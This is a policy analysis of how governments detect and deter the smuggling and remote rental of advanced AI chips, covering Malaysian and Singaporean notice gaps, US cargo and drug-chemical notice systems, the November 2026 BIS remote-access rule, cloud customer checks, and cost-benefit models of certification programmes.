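The available clues suggest that some exporters never filed notice. Johari said on 12 November that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them (The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). Two weeks later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said Malaysia hadn't approved the shipments in question (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). If both ministers are right and the chips left after July 2025, they left without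 the permit the ministry says they needed. But they may have left earlier, when no permit was required. In mid-November the ministry was still checking with customs whether the companies under suspicion had re-exported any chips, and had announced no finding of wrongdoing.

In November 2026, 16 months after the directive, the Digital Ministry was still reviewing whether existing laws could be used against the re-export of chips under American restrictions. Customs officers who suspect a shipment need a clear answer to that question.

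### What Malaysia plans to add

The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that Malaysia's disclosure duty will cover only chips under American export controls, and that the Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The ministry says it will also use the duty to collect information about customers, which it lacks for Chinese customers. The bill would cover electricity use as well as chip imports. Of 117 approved data-centre projects, 55 have started operating.

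This would fill the most obvious gap, but how well it works depends largely on who has to file. Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, for example, brings its own servers into buildings that other companies run. If the law puts the duty on the building's operator, the operator will have to ask its tenants what they brought in, and may get a false answer. A trader that imports servers and sells them on from a warehouse has no data centre and might never have to report. An importer's declaration at customs would cover both cases if the importer described the goods honestly.

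The electricity figures will be of limited help. Tom's Hardware argued that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips in a building from its power use alone, according to The Vanguard USA. The 4,000 H100s in the invented order, at 700 watts each, would draw at most 2.8 megawatts. Removing them all from a data centre that uses 50 megawatts would cut its consumption by less than 6%, and losing an ordinary tenant could do the same. Power data is much better for detecting a lie on the scale of the Super Micro case, and the electricity company could compare its own meter readings with the operator's report.

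Johari hadn't said whether operators would have to give the models and serial numbers of their chips, or whether anyone would inspect the sites. Without serial numbers, a count of servers can't show whether the ones that arrived have been swapped for older or borrowed ones. The 2025 export form has no field for serial numbers.

### Singapore: bills in one place, boxes in another

Singapore has the opposite problem to Malaysia's. A great many chips appear in its companies' accounts and hardly any appear at its port.

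The *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, cited an Nvidia filing that called shipments to Singapore "insignificant", although Singapore accounted for about 22% of the company's revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2024. Tan See Leng, a minister in the same department, later said that Nvidia's physical deliveries to Singapore were worth less than 1% of its revenue in that quarter (Heijmans, 2025). According to the ministry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*, these products mostly went to large companies and the government, and the rest of the revenue attributed to Singapore involved no shipments into the country.

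The explanation is plausible, since international companies often buy through an office in Singapore, but the figure is open to doubt. Jamus Lim, an opposition member of parliament, challenged it on the day Tan gave it, citing Nvidia's total revenue of $91 billion in the nine months to October 2024 (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (2025)). If deliveries were just under 1% of that revenue for all nine months, they could have been worth up to about $900 million. At the prices in the Super Micro case, that would buy roughly 29,000 chips, a large number to smuggle even though it is a small share of Nvidia's sales.

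The 1% also covers only Nvidia's own sales to Singapore. When Dell or Super Micro buys a chip, builds it into a server and sells the server to a Singapore distributor, Nvidia may record the chip sale under another country. Singapore's known smuggling cases involve such servers, so the official figure may exclude the most suspicious route.

The Aperia case showed that a notice needs both the destination and the buyer's address. A form with only the destination would leave out the company that paid.

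In February 2025, Singapore police arrested three men on suspicion of fraud. The men allegedly made false declarations to server suppliers about the end users before sending Nvidia-powered servers to Malaysia, according to TrendForce. The suppliers had asked who the servers were for, but the investigation began with an anonymous tip, which didn't come from any foreign government (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of media conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025)).

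Singapore's authorities are examining whether other servers that went through the city to Malaysia were sent on elsewhere, contrary to the exporters' declarations. They can read the declarations, but the evidence that would prove them false is in Malaysia, which kept no record of the importer. Both governments say they want to stop smuggling, but each has about half of what it needs to detect it. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, said in November 2026 that Singapore had no information about some activities abroad and "can't do investigations in other countries" (The Straits Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026)).

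### American cargo data

The United States has collected advance notices on ordinary cargo for more than twenty years, through three main systems. All three were set up to keep bombs and other weapons off ships and aircraft, so Customs and Border Protection wants the data before the cargo is loaded.

- Under the 24-hour rule, which CBP began enforcing in 2003, a shipping line sends CBP its cargo list at least 24 hours before it loads a container bound for the United States at a foreign port. CBP can tell it not to load.
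- Under the importer security filing, which dates from 2009, the importer adds ten facts, including the seller, the buyer, the manufacturer and the place where workers packed the container. The shipping line adds a plan of where each container sits on the ship and messages about the container's movements.
- Air cargo advance screening began as a pilot in late 2010, after terrorists in Yemen hid bombs in printer cartridges and sent them by air freight. It became compulsory in 2018. Airlines and freight companies send a few basic facts, such as the sender, the recipient and a description of the goods, before loading.

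Companies nearly always file. A 2017 GAO audit of the importer filing found very high filing rates for both the importers' data and the ships' loading plans. The $5,000 penalty per violation and CBP's power to hold the container help, but the more basic reason is that a container arrives at an American port whether or not anyone has filed, so CBP can see that a notice is missing. Malaysia has no equivalent check on a server leaving the country under a false description.

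CBP couldn't tell GAO how many of the required messages about container movements it was receiving, because it had no independent way to know how many the shipping lines should have sent. It also hadn't enforced the requirement to send them.

Accuracy is a weaker point. GAO told Congress in 2004 that cargo lists were among the least reliable information for choosing which containers to search. A shipping line usually hasn't looked inside the container and repeats what its customer says. CBP asked importers for their own data partly for this reason, since an importer knows what it bought and from whom. This makes honest notices more accurate, but smugglers don't declare drugs on any of these forms, and CBP's officers still find them with scanners, dogs and searches.

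CBP's computers use the notices to score every shipment, but in 2015 GAO found that CBP's targeting units applied different standards when deciding not to examine shipments scored as high-risk, and often recorded the wrong reason for the decision. An official who waives a hold on a shipment of AI chips should have to record why, so that a supervisor can notice if the same distributor keeps getting waivers.

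In 2017, eight years after the importer filing began, nobody had measured whether it worked. CBP's officers told GAO that the extra data helped them identify risky shipments, and they may well be right, but CBP hadn't collected figures to show it, such as how many seizures the data had led to. GAO recommended that CBP collect them, and CBP agreed. CBP could have run a fairly simple test by scoring past shipments with and without the importers' data and counting the known seizures its computer would have missed without the data. BIS could plan the same test for chip notices before it receives the first one.

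### Notices for drug-making chemicals

The closest model for what Malaysia and Singapore lack is a system for the chemical trade. Acetic anhydride is used to make both aspirin and heroin, so governments want to allow most of the trade in it and stop a small part, much as they do with AI chips.

A 1988 United Nations convention lets a country ask to be notified before certain chemicals are sent to it. Since 2006, governments have sent these notices through PEN Online ("pre-export notification"), a system run by the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the UN drug treaties. For example, a factory that wants to sell 20 tonnes of acetic anhydride to a company in another country asks its own government for permission. That government notifies the buyer's government, which can check whether the company exists, has a permit and could use 20 tonnes in its business. If any of these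 checks fails, the buyer's government objects, and the exporting government can stop the shipment before it leaves.

This puts the question to the officials who can most easily visit the buyer.

Governments send tens of thousands of these notices a year, and importing countries object to well under one in ten. Many objections concern an expired permit or an unregistered importer, which the seller can correct before trying again, so the number of objections overstates how many diversions the system stops directly. It may also understate the system's benefit, because traffickers have less reason to try if they know the buyer's government will check.

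The system has two persistent weaknesses. First, when an importing government doesn't respond in time, the exporting government has to decide alone, and it often lets the shipment go. Second, traffickers have moved to trade that needs no notice. They buy controlled chemicals inside a country and smuggle them out, or they order substitutes that aren't on the list. When the chemical APAAN became a popular starting point for amphetamine, governments added it to the list in 2014, and traffickers turned to other substitutes.

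Chip smugglers have similar options. Hao Global bought its chips inside the United States, where no export notice was due. A dealer could also switch to chips slightly below the performance threshold, though the buyer would then get worse chips. Chips are easier to control than chemicals in one respect, because very few companies make them and each chip has a serial number. But chips don't get used up as chemicals do, so a server can be honestly imported, run for a year and then diverted.

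### Which conditions fail, and what a chip notice would need

| | Filed? | True? | Read in time? | Can officials act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's chip export notice | Unknown, with some signs of unreported exports | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, but the legal basis is disputed |
| Singapore's server declarations | Yes, in the suspected cases | Allegedly not | A tip came first in the 2025 fraud case | Only inside Singapore |
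| US cargo data | Nearly always | Often vague or second-hand | Yes, by computer | Yes, before loading |
| Drug-chemical notices | Usually, for listed chemicals | The buyer's government can check | Not when that government is silent | Yes, before export |

False notices are probably the most common problem, because every serious smuggler has a reason to lie and officials can't detect the lie from the form alone. Notices go unfiled mainly where officials have no independent way to see the goods. Failures to act happen across borders, when one government has the notice and another has the evidence. Whether notices are read is hardest to judge, because an agency that ignores them rarely says so publicly.

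Both the American seller and the importer would therefore need to file a chip notice. The seller would report the buyer, the building, the quantity and the serial numbers before the servers left, and the importer would report the same facts on arrival. For the invented order, both notices should list the same 500 serial numbers. If they don't, an official can ask why, and if one of those servers later appears in an export filing, the record will show where it should have been. Any resale would need its own notice, or the record would end at the first distributor.

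Customs would have to refuse a controlled server without a valid confirmation number, as happens under the exception for less powerful chips. This won't stop a box with a false label, so officers would also have to open some boxes at random. If officials visited 200 addresses a year, chosen at random from the notices rather than by the screening software, they could estimate how many notices were false. None of these systems seems to measure that well.

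The notice should also go to the government of the country where the chips are headed, with a deadline for an answer. That would give Johari much of the list he asked Washington for. Large orders could wait for that government's reply, while small ones could go ahead if it missed the deadline. Royce Tan, the analyst at MBSB Research, said Malaysia should first set up a secure, confidential way to report, so officials can identify the affected data centres without exposing business secrets. American companies would want the same assurance from Malaysia before BIS shared their customers' names.

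Foreign governments may still decline to act on what they learn. The Malaysian ministry says it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told Parliament on 1 December that Malaysia wouldn't accept conditions that stopped Chinese companies from investing there and making chips for their own country. Chinese investment is a separate issue from smuggling Nvidia's chips, and Malaysia says it won't let itself be used to get around export controls. But the US government can't assume that notifying Malaysia will lead to a raid in Johor, and BIS has the most leverage before the servers leave the seller's warehouse.

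## Misuse through rented computing power

A company in Shenzhen that can't buy 1,000 H100s may still be able to rent them in Johor, where neither a shipping notice nor a count of servers would show anything wrong. Chinese companies have rented computing power on a large scale. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was "a top customer at Oracle, Google, and several other clouds".

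Catching misuse requires knowing who is renting computing power, how much they can use and what they are doing with it. To find out, American officials proposed in 2024 that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. In November 2026 they also began to control chip sales to data centres abroad according to whom those data centres serve.

### How the November 2026 control works

Take the invented operator with 500 servers and 4,000 chips. Its supplier needs a licence anyway because the building is in Malaysia, but the remote-access control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, would apply in the same way in Germany or Japan. It works roughly as follows:

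1. The supplier asks the operator about its customers. It needs enough information to tell whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them.
2. The supplier adds up the computing power that companies with headquarters in those places can use, or will be able to use. If the total is above 12 million TPP, it needs a licence before it ships anything to that data centre. No licence exception applies, and BIS judges each application case by case.
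3. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. The supplier has to settle the doubt before shipping.
4. If the total is below the limit, the supplier must still warn the operator that going over it later requires BIS's permission.
5. If the operator does go over the limit later, the operator itself needs a licence. BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer", although the servers stay where they are.

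A supplier can't avoid the control by not asking questions, because "knowledge" in the export regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the control, unlike the five-country licence requirement, has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

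Splitting the chips between buildings doesn't avoid the limit if a network joins them into one pool. If the operator rents 400 chips in Johor and 400 in Indonesia to the same Chinese company, which uses them together, BIS counts the two sites as "linked data centers", and the 800 chips exceed the limit. The Chinese company can't avoid the limit by renting through another company either. Holland & Knight notes that if a Singapore start-up rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company, BIS counts that as access for the Chinese company. The operator therefore has to know something about its customers' customers.

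BIS made one exemption, for computing power that customers use only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed. The arrangement must be reported to BIS, and the exemption doesn't cover systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). BIS reasons that recommender systems don't pose the same national security threat. But modern recommenders can use much the same kind of neural network as chatbots, so an operator would probably have to take the customer's word for what the chips were doing. The exemption is therefore the weakest part of the control, and ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommendations, is the sort of customer that could use it.

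Data centres that were already over the limit on 19 November 2026 have 90 days to get a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for a decision when the 90 days end. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" for operators that continue without a licence, but according to WilmerHale it doesn't identify which existing prohibition they would be breaking. An operator with 2,000 chips rented to Chinese companies may have to decide in February 2027 whether to cut off those customers without knowing whether the law requires it.

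### Where the line falls

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them stay below the 12 million limit and 758 exceed it. With eight chips per server, 94 servers are under the limit and 95 exceed it. For Nvidia's newer chips, National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s are enough to exceed it.

BIS also reads an older control, from October 2023, as covering some rentals. That control requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS now says that this includes sales to a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. The two tests can give opposite answers:

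| Chips rented to one Chinese company | TPP | Share of the data centre | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of 4,000 | 11.1 million | 17.5% | No | No |
| 1,000 of 4,000 | 15.8 million | 25% | Yes | No |
| 2,100 of 4,000 | 33.2 million | 52.5% | Yes | Yes |
| 300 of 500 | 4.7 million | 60% | No | Yes |

If the operator rents out 1,000 chips, its supplier needs a licence for all 500 servers, because the control depends on what the data centre does as a whole. According to WilmerHale's description of the rule, the operator also has to count its covered customers' chips together. Three Chinese companies with 300 chips each would put it over the limit, though none would come close alone.

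The limit caps how much computing power customers can use at once, but not how long they can use it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has slower links to other chips. A customer with 700 H100s would use that many chip-hours in about five and a half months. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier experiments, so building such a model would take longer, but the limit would still be more likely to delay a patient developer than to stop one.

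A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected operators, giving it 3,500 chips without exceeding the limit at any of them. Without fast links between the sites, it couldn't easily train one model on all the chips, but it could run separate experiments or answer users' questions. BIS can tell particular companies that they need a licence even below the limit, but it would first have to find out about all five contracts, and each operator knows only about its own. As with orders split among several distributors, reports to a single authority would reveal the total.

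BIS doesn't seem to have required such reports from operators. The supplier asks its questions before a sale. After that, BIS depends on the operator to notice that it is about to cross the limit and to apply. Under the data-centre certification programme that BIS abolished on the same day, members would have listed their customers every six months.

### The 2024 proposal on cloud customers

The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 grew out of concern about foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, attacking from them and quickly moving to others, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Renting in the United States gave them an American internet address, and the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks, The Record reported.

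Cloud companies often knew very little about these customers. Some companies told the Commerce Department that providers normally asked for an email address and a means of payment but otherwise had no common practice. Under the proposal, an American company that rented out servers would have had to verify every foreign customer's identity. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, it would have collected names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses, and similar facts about anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. If it couldn't establish who a customer was, it would have had to watch the account more closely or close it.

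The proposal would also have required cloud companies to tell the department when they knew that a deal could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would have included at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. The department would have defined "large" in technical terms and updated the definition as the technology changed. Foreign resellers, which rent servers from an American company and rent them out again, would also have had to check their customers and report training runs.

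The proposal combined disclosure with something like certification. A provider could write to the commerce secretary describing its programme for deterring abuse. If the secretary found that the programme followed the best security practices, the provider would be exempt from the identity checks. Many companies had asked for such an exemption, but others thought any exemption would defeat the proposal's purpose.

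The department sensibly described the exemption as relief from the identity checks, not from the reports on training runs. In the earlier example of exempting certified companies from screening, officials could keep the notices and read them last. Here, an exempt provider would stop collecting names, so an investigator who traced an attack to one of its servers might find nobody on file. A company could get the exemption on the basis of a written description, and the department was still asking the public what standards to apply. Without inspections, the exemption would have amounted to self-certification.

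The 2024 proposal and the November 2026 control cover almost opposite halves of the rental market. The proposal left out the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies (Kelley Drye, 2024), while the November control applies only to chips that have left the United States. If a Chinese company rents 1,000 chips in Virginia, the proposal would have required the provider to identify the company, but the November control doesn't apply. If it rents the same number from the Malaysian operator, the November control applies, but the proposal wouldn't have, unless the operator was reselling an American company's service.

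The department appears never to have finalized the 2024 rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed and not enacted. The part on AI training was based on the same revoked Biden order as the proposal on computing clusters. The identity checks were based on an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, so a later administration could revive them more easily than the part on AI training.

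### What a cloud provider can see

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the best-known case for customer checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that cloud companies identify customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. They argued that controls on rental can be more precise than controls on sales, because a provider can limit a customer's use or end it at any time, but no one can remotely switch off a chip that has already been exported.

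In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Egan and several colleagues concluded that providers can usually tell, without reading a customer's data, how much computing power a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference (running a finished model). Much of this information comes from records that providers already keep for billing and maintenance.

Customers who train a large model use chips in a different pattern from those who run one for the public, and a provider can see this in how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them. During training, hundreds or thousands of chips work in step for weeks and exchange results at regular intervals. When a model is running for the public, smaller groups of chips work separately, and the traffic rises and falls with the time of day.

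A provider can't tell from these patterns what a model is for. A company training a model to steer warehouse robots could look the same as one training a model to steer military drones. Customers often encrypt their data, and contracts usually forbid the provider to look at it. A customer could also disguise training by pausing it or adding pointless traffic, though it would pay for the wasted time. Providers that rent out whole machines without installing their own software see less, and a colocation operator may see little more than electricity use and network traffic.

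This supports BIS's choice of test. A cloud provider must know how many chips it has assigned to each customer in order to send bills, so the November control depends mostly on a number that providers already have and that an inspector could check against invoices. It is harder to know who the customer is.

### Do customer checks work?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether cloud companies' customer checks reduce misuse. According to The Record, cloud companies have argued that sophisticated attackers would use fake identities to get past the checks. The companies had a financial interest in saying so, but their argument is hard to dismiss.

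A test of firms that set up companies for clients offers some indirect evidence. Under international standards, these firms should identify their clients. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed more than 3,700 such firms in 182 countries, posing as consultants who wanted a company that nobody could trace to them. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. So a customer who wants to hide behind a new company can probably find somebody to create one, and a cloud provider would then be checking a real company whose stated purpose is false.

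Large customers are easier to examine than the hackers who worried the Commerce Department. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for each chip, 1,000 H100s cost about $17.5 million a year. With that much revenue, a provider can afford to visit the customer's office, ask to see its accounts and find out who pays the bills. But as the Hao Global case showed, a supplier that wants a large sale may accept a signed promise instead of making such checks.

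BIS could test this by copying the shell-company study. Its staff could pose as customers with hidden Chinese owners, try to rent 1,000 chips from a sample of data centres and count how many operators asked the right questions. If a certification programme existed again, the test would also show whether certified operators check their customers better than others.

### Can BIS regulate a service?

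BIS gets its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate the export, re-export and transfer abroad of goods, software and technology. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*, written before the rule, argues that renting out computing time is none of these. BIS used to agree, reasoning in a 2009 advisory opinion that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". In 2014 it advised that customers who use software in the cloud without downloading it aren't receiving an export.

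Many members of Congress also thought the law needed to change. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The bill would give BIS explicit power over remote access. Dave McCormick, a Republican who introduced the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when somebody trains a model on chips remotely. WilmerHale reports that BIS had supported the bill. It hadn't become law by mid-November, but BIS issued its rule anyway. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

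The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the control a "logical extension" of its existing limits on chips. This argument is fairly strong where a supplier is sending servers abroad, because servers are goods and BIS has long made export licences depend on how the buyer will use the goods. The argument is much weaker where an operator signs up a new customer for servers it already has, because the servers don't move or change owner.

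If a court accepted BIS's power over chip sales but not over later rentals, suppliers would still have to ask about customers before shipping. But an operator could rent 1,000 chips to a Chinese company the day after delivery and risk only being refused its next order of chips, much as a certified operator risks losing its certificate.

BIS's weakest claim is that the 2023 control has always covered data centres that mainly serve Chinese companies. In May 2025 it treated renting to such companies for AI training as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. After that announcement, an article in the National Law Review concluded that no American export control would restrict the rental of computing power once BIS had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS now advises companies that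 broke the 2023 control, under its reading, to report themselves. A company that sold servers to a Johor data centre in 2024 could reasonably reply that nobody had told it the sale was forbidden.

The courts may take years to settle this. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the usual rules for suing federal agencies, so a judge might not consider the question until BIS penalises somebody.

### Privacy and lost business

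The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for companies that run internet infrastructure, had "grave concerns" about the 2024 proposal. It warned of harm to internet users around the world who value the privacy of personal and commercial information, and ultimately to American national security. Other companies asked how the checks would fit with European and Californian privacy laws. The Commerce Department answered that those laws either didn't protect the information the department wanted or made exceptions for this kind of collection.

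This doesn't fully answer the objection. A student in Brazil who rented one small server would have had to hand over identity details, which hackers could then steal from the cloud company. Egan and Heim's threshold answers it better because it would exempt nearly all customers. The November 2026 control also has a threshold, but suppliers are expected to find out whether anyone in a D:5 country owns or controls any of a data centre's customers, so the operator has to check them all. It may then have to show the results to its chip supplier, which might also sell to its competitors. An independent auditor could check the customer list and give the supplier only the total TPP rented to covered companies, but BIS hasn't said whether it would accept this.

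Companies also told the department that foreign customers would move to cloud providers based outside the United States. The department said it had tried to keep the costs down. This complaint applies less to the November control, which covers American chips wherever they are and whoever owns the data centre. A Chinese company gains nothing by moving from an American cloud provider's data centre in Singapore to a Singaporean provider's data centre with the same Nvidia chips, although it could still switch to Chinese chips.

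Operators abroad have the best reason to complain. A Chinese company that the Malaysian operator has to turn away can still rent the same 1,000 chips in Virginia, where section 744.24 doesn't apply. The US government might prefer this, since American investigators can get a court order for a data centre in Virginia much more easily than for one in Johor. But the Chinese company could train the same model in either place. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap, because its definition of remote access includes chips inside the United States.

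## Costs, and the incentives to join or to report truthfully

Checking customers takes an operator time, and turning some away loses it money. Whether companies will do this voluntarily, and whether they will tell the truth in reports the law requires, depends largely on what they stand to gain or lose.

### Two conditions

A company has a reason to join an audited-partner programme when:

*faster access + fewer checks + better reputation > security + audits + exposure to inspection*

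The invented Malaysian operator with 4,000 chips could earn $192,000 a day at an illustrative rent of $2 an hour for each chip. If a certificate saved the operator a 90-day wait for a licence, it could be worth up to $17 million in rent, though some of that income would only be delayed by the wait, not lost. The reputational benefit is harder to price, but a certificate might win over a tenant that worries about the security of its model weights.

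An operator that joins the certification program pays for guards, monitoring software, the auditor's fee and staff time. Inspection also has drawbacks for honest operators, because a customer list can leak and some tenants dislike inspectors. A dishonest operator faces the same drawbacks and also risks getting caught. An inspection that is hard to fool therefore deters smugglers from joining more than it deters anyone else.

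Nobody chooses whether to join a disclosure scheme, so what matters there is whether people file truthfully. Somebody who cares only about money will tell the truth when:

*chance of detection × sanction > profit from lying*

Sanctions include fines, prison, confiscated servers and lost business. Certified companies also file reports, so a certification programme has to give companies reason both to join and to report truthfully.

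### Bakshi and Gans's model

Bakshi and Gans (2010), in *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain*, worked out when companies would join CTPAT. In their model, the American customs agency, CBP, first decides how often and how thoroughly to inspect members' and non-members' containers, how often to audit members, and how much to fine those that cheat. Each trading company then decides whether to join. Finally, terrorists choose the containers most likely to get a weapon through.

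A member pays for better security and for its audits. In return, CBP opens fewer of its containers, so it waits less at the port than a non-member. A company joins only if meeting the standards costs it less than the delay that membership removes.

This reward is limited because traders stop shipping if inspections cost them too much. In the model, CBP has too few inspectors to remove the threat and inspects as much as traders will tolerate. The reward then equals the highest inspection cost traders will accept, multiplied by the share of inspections a member avoids. If traders will accept delays that cost 3% of a shipment's value, and CBP inspects members a third as often as non-members, membership is worth 2% of the shipment's value. A company whose security and audits cost more than that won't join.

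Audits are necessary because otherwise every member would take the reward and skip the security. The model gives a simple rule for how many to do. If the fine for cheating is *k* times the benefit of membership, CBP should audit a fraction 1 ÷ (1 + *k*) of members each year:

| Fine, as a multiple of a year's benefit | Share of members to audit each year |
|---|---|
| None, but the cheat loses the year's benefit | All |
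| 1 | One half |
| 2 | One third |
| 3 | One quarter |
| 9 | One tenth |

At the time, CBP planned to recheck members only once every three years, which would be often enough only if the fine were twice the benefit. A programme that can't fine its members can get a similar effect by excluding members who cheat for several more years, as long as membership in those years is worth something to them.

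Bakshi and Gans assume that an audit always finds a cheat. The Gujarat auditors and the replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest that audits can miss some. If an audit finds only half the cheats, the authority has to do twice as many audits or impose a larger penalty.

In the model, CBP might inspect some non-members' cargo more than security requires, purely to push companies into joining. This never happened in the paper's numerical examples, but BIS could do something similar by processing licences slowly, which would hurt honest operators too small to afford certification. Membership in the model also falls when CBP gets more inspectors, because CBP then relies less on companies' own security. Similarly, if BIS hired more staff and issued licences within two weeks, fewer operators would want a certificate, but that wouldn't mean the certification scheme had failed.

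In the model, a programme like CTPAT leaves CBP better off and traders no worse off. This result assumes that joining makes a company's cargo safer, which customs data haven't established. Companies that cheat in the model gain only what they save by skipping measures such as a fence or a background check, while a data-centre operator can make far more by selling its servers to China.

### What CTPAT members said

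Government security programmes have tens of thousands of members worldwide (Nikoofal, Pourakbar and Gumus, 2023, *Securing containerized supply chain through public and private partnership*), so the reward for joining must be enough for many companies. CBP has paid researchers several times to ask its members about this reward.

*Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Cost/Benefit Survey* (Diop and Hartman, 2007) reports the first large survey, a University of Virginia study with 1,756 responses. Importers said they spent an average of $66,353 on compliance in 2005, compared with $35,006 on security in the last full year before they joined. The difference is about $31,000 a year, although some importers might have raised their spending anyway after the attacks of 2001.

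The main benefit, fewer inspections, was less visible. About 35% of the importers who answered the question said that CBP now inspected them less often, 44% saw no change and nearly 7% saw more inspections. CBP was inspecting much more cargo by then, so some of those who saw no change may still have been better off than non-members. The University of Virginia (2007) said the programme was "working well". About 57% of members thought the benefits at least matched the costs.

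Rough arithmetic shows why many were unimpressed. Bakshi and Gans cite an average value of about $27,000 for containers entering American ports in 2004, and an estimate that each day of delay costs up to 0.5% of a container's value, or about $134. To recover $31,000 a year, an importer would have to avoid around 234 days of delay across all its containers. CBP inspected roughly 5% of non-members' containers, so an importer with 1,000 containers a year could expect about 50 inspections. Even if membership eliminated all of them, each would have to have caused nearly five days of delay for the savings to cover the cost. An importer with 20,000 containers would recover it easily.

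Later surveys fit this. *Balancing Supply Chain Security and Economic Efficiency* (2022), a brochure, reports that 3,901 members answered the university's 2010 survey. The share that saw a net benefit was 36.5% among the smallest companies and rose with company size. It also rose with time in the programme, from 30.2% in the first year to 47.7% after more than five years. This may be because members learn to use the programme better, or because those that find it disappointing leave.

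A third of the more than 11,000 members answered the next survey, according to CT Strategies' *A Holistic Assessment of CBP's CTPAT Program*. This time 51% said the benefits outweighed the costs, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CTPAT members see benefits but seek improvements, study finds*, while more than half had moderate or higher costs.

All these surveys covered only companies that had chosen to join, so they can't show how many stayed out because of the cost. Still, if only about half of those companies think a programme is worth it, the reward is probably modest.

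### Food imports: a voluntary programme beside a compulsory notice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies both approaches to the same food imports. Since December 2003 it has required notice of nearly every food shipment before it arrives, at least two hours ahead by road, four by air or rail and eight by sea. Officials can hold or refuse food that arrives without notice. The agency receives more than ten million notices a year.

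The FDA's Voluntary Qualified Importer Program (VQIP) gives importers with a good record faster entry for their goods. They have to run a quality assurance programme, get their foreign suppliers certified by an accredited auditor and pay an annual fee, which the FDA first estimated at about $16,400. The FDA planned for up to 200 importers in the first year, but only a handful have joined.

The joining condition explains this fairly well. The FDA physically examines only one or two percent of food shipments, so most would go unexamined even without membership. CTPAT charges no fee, and delays at sea ports and land borders cost its members more.

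As with other cargo notices, officials can easily see when one is missing, but not when one is false.

### What BIS thinks the paperwork costs

When BIS created its data-centre programme in 2024, it estimated that each application would take an operator 29.4 minutes to complete, according to the Federal Register. Each application had to describe the operator's customers, security and computing needs.

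BIS took the figure from its general online filing system, where it is an average over licence applications and product classification requests. The system's total of 33,133 hours a year implies about 68,000 submissions, most of them much simpler than a data centre's. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* gives an official estimate of 15 hours for a company asking to come off the Entity List. A realistic figure for a data centre would probably be in the hundreds of hours, not including the work of buying equipment such as cameras.

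BIS estimates that each task under its ordinary licensing and reporting rules takes between a few seconds and four hours, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks OK to Keep Tracking Export Shenanigans* (2026). This is believable for a seller that copies a buyer's name and address from an invoice. The 2024 proposal on computing clusters would have required more work. BIS estimated a total of about 5,000 hours a year and expected no more than 15 companies to be over the threshold, which comes to more than 300 hours each.

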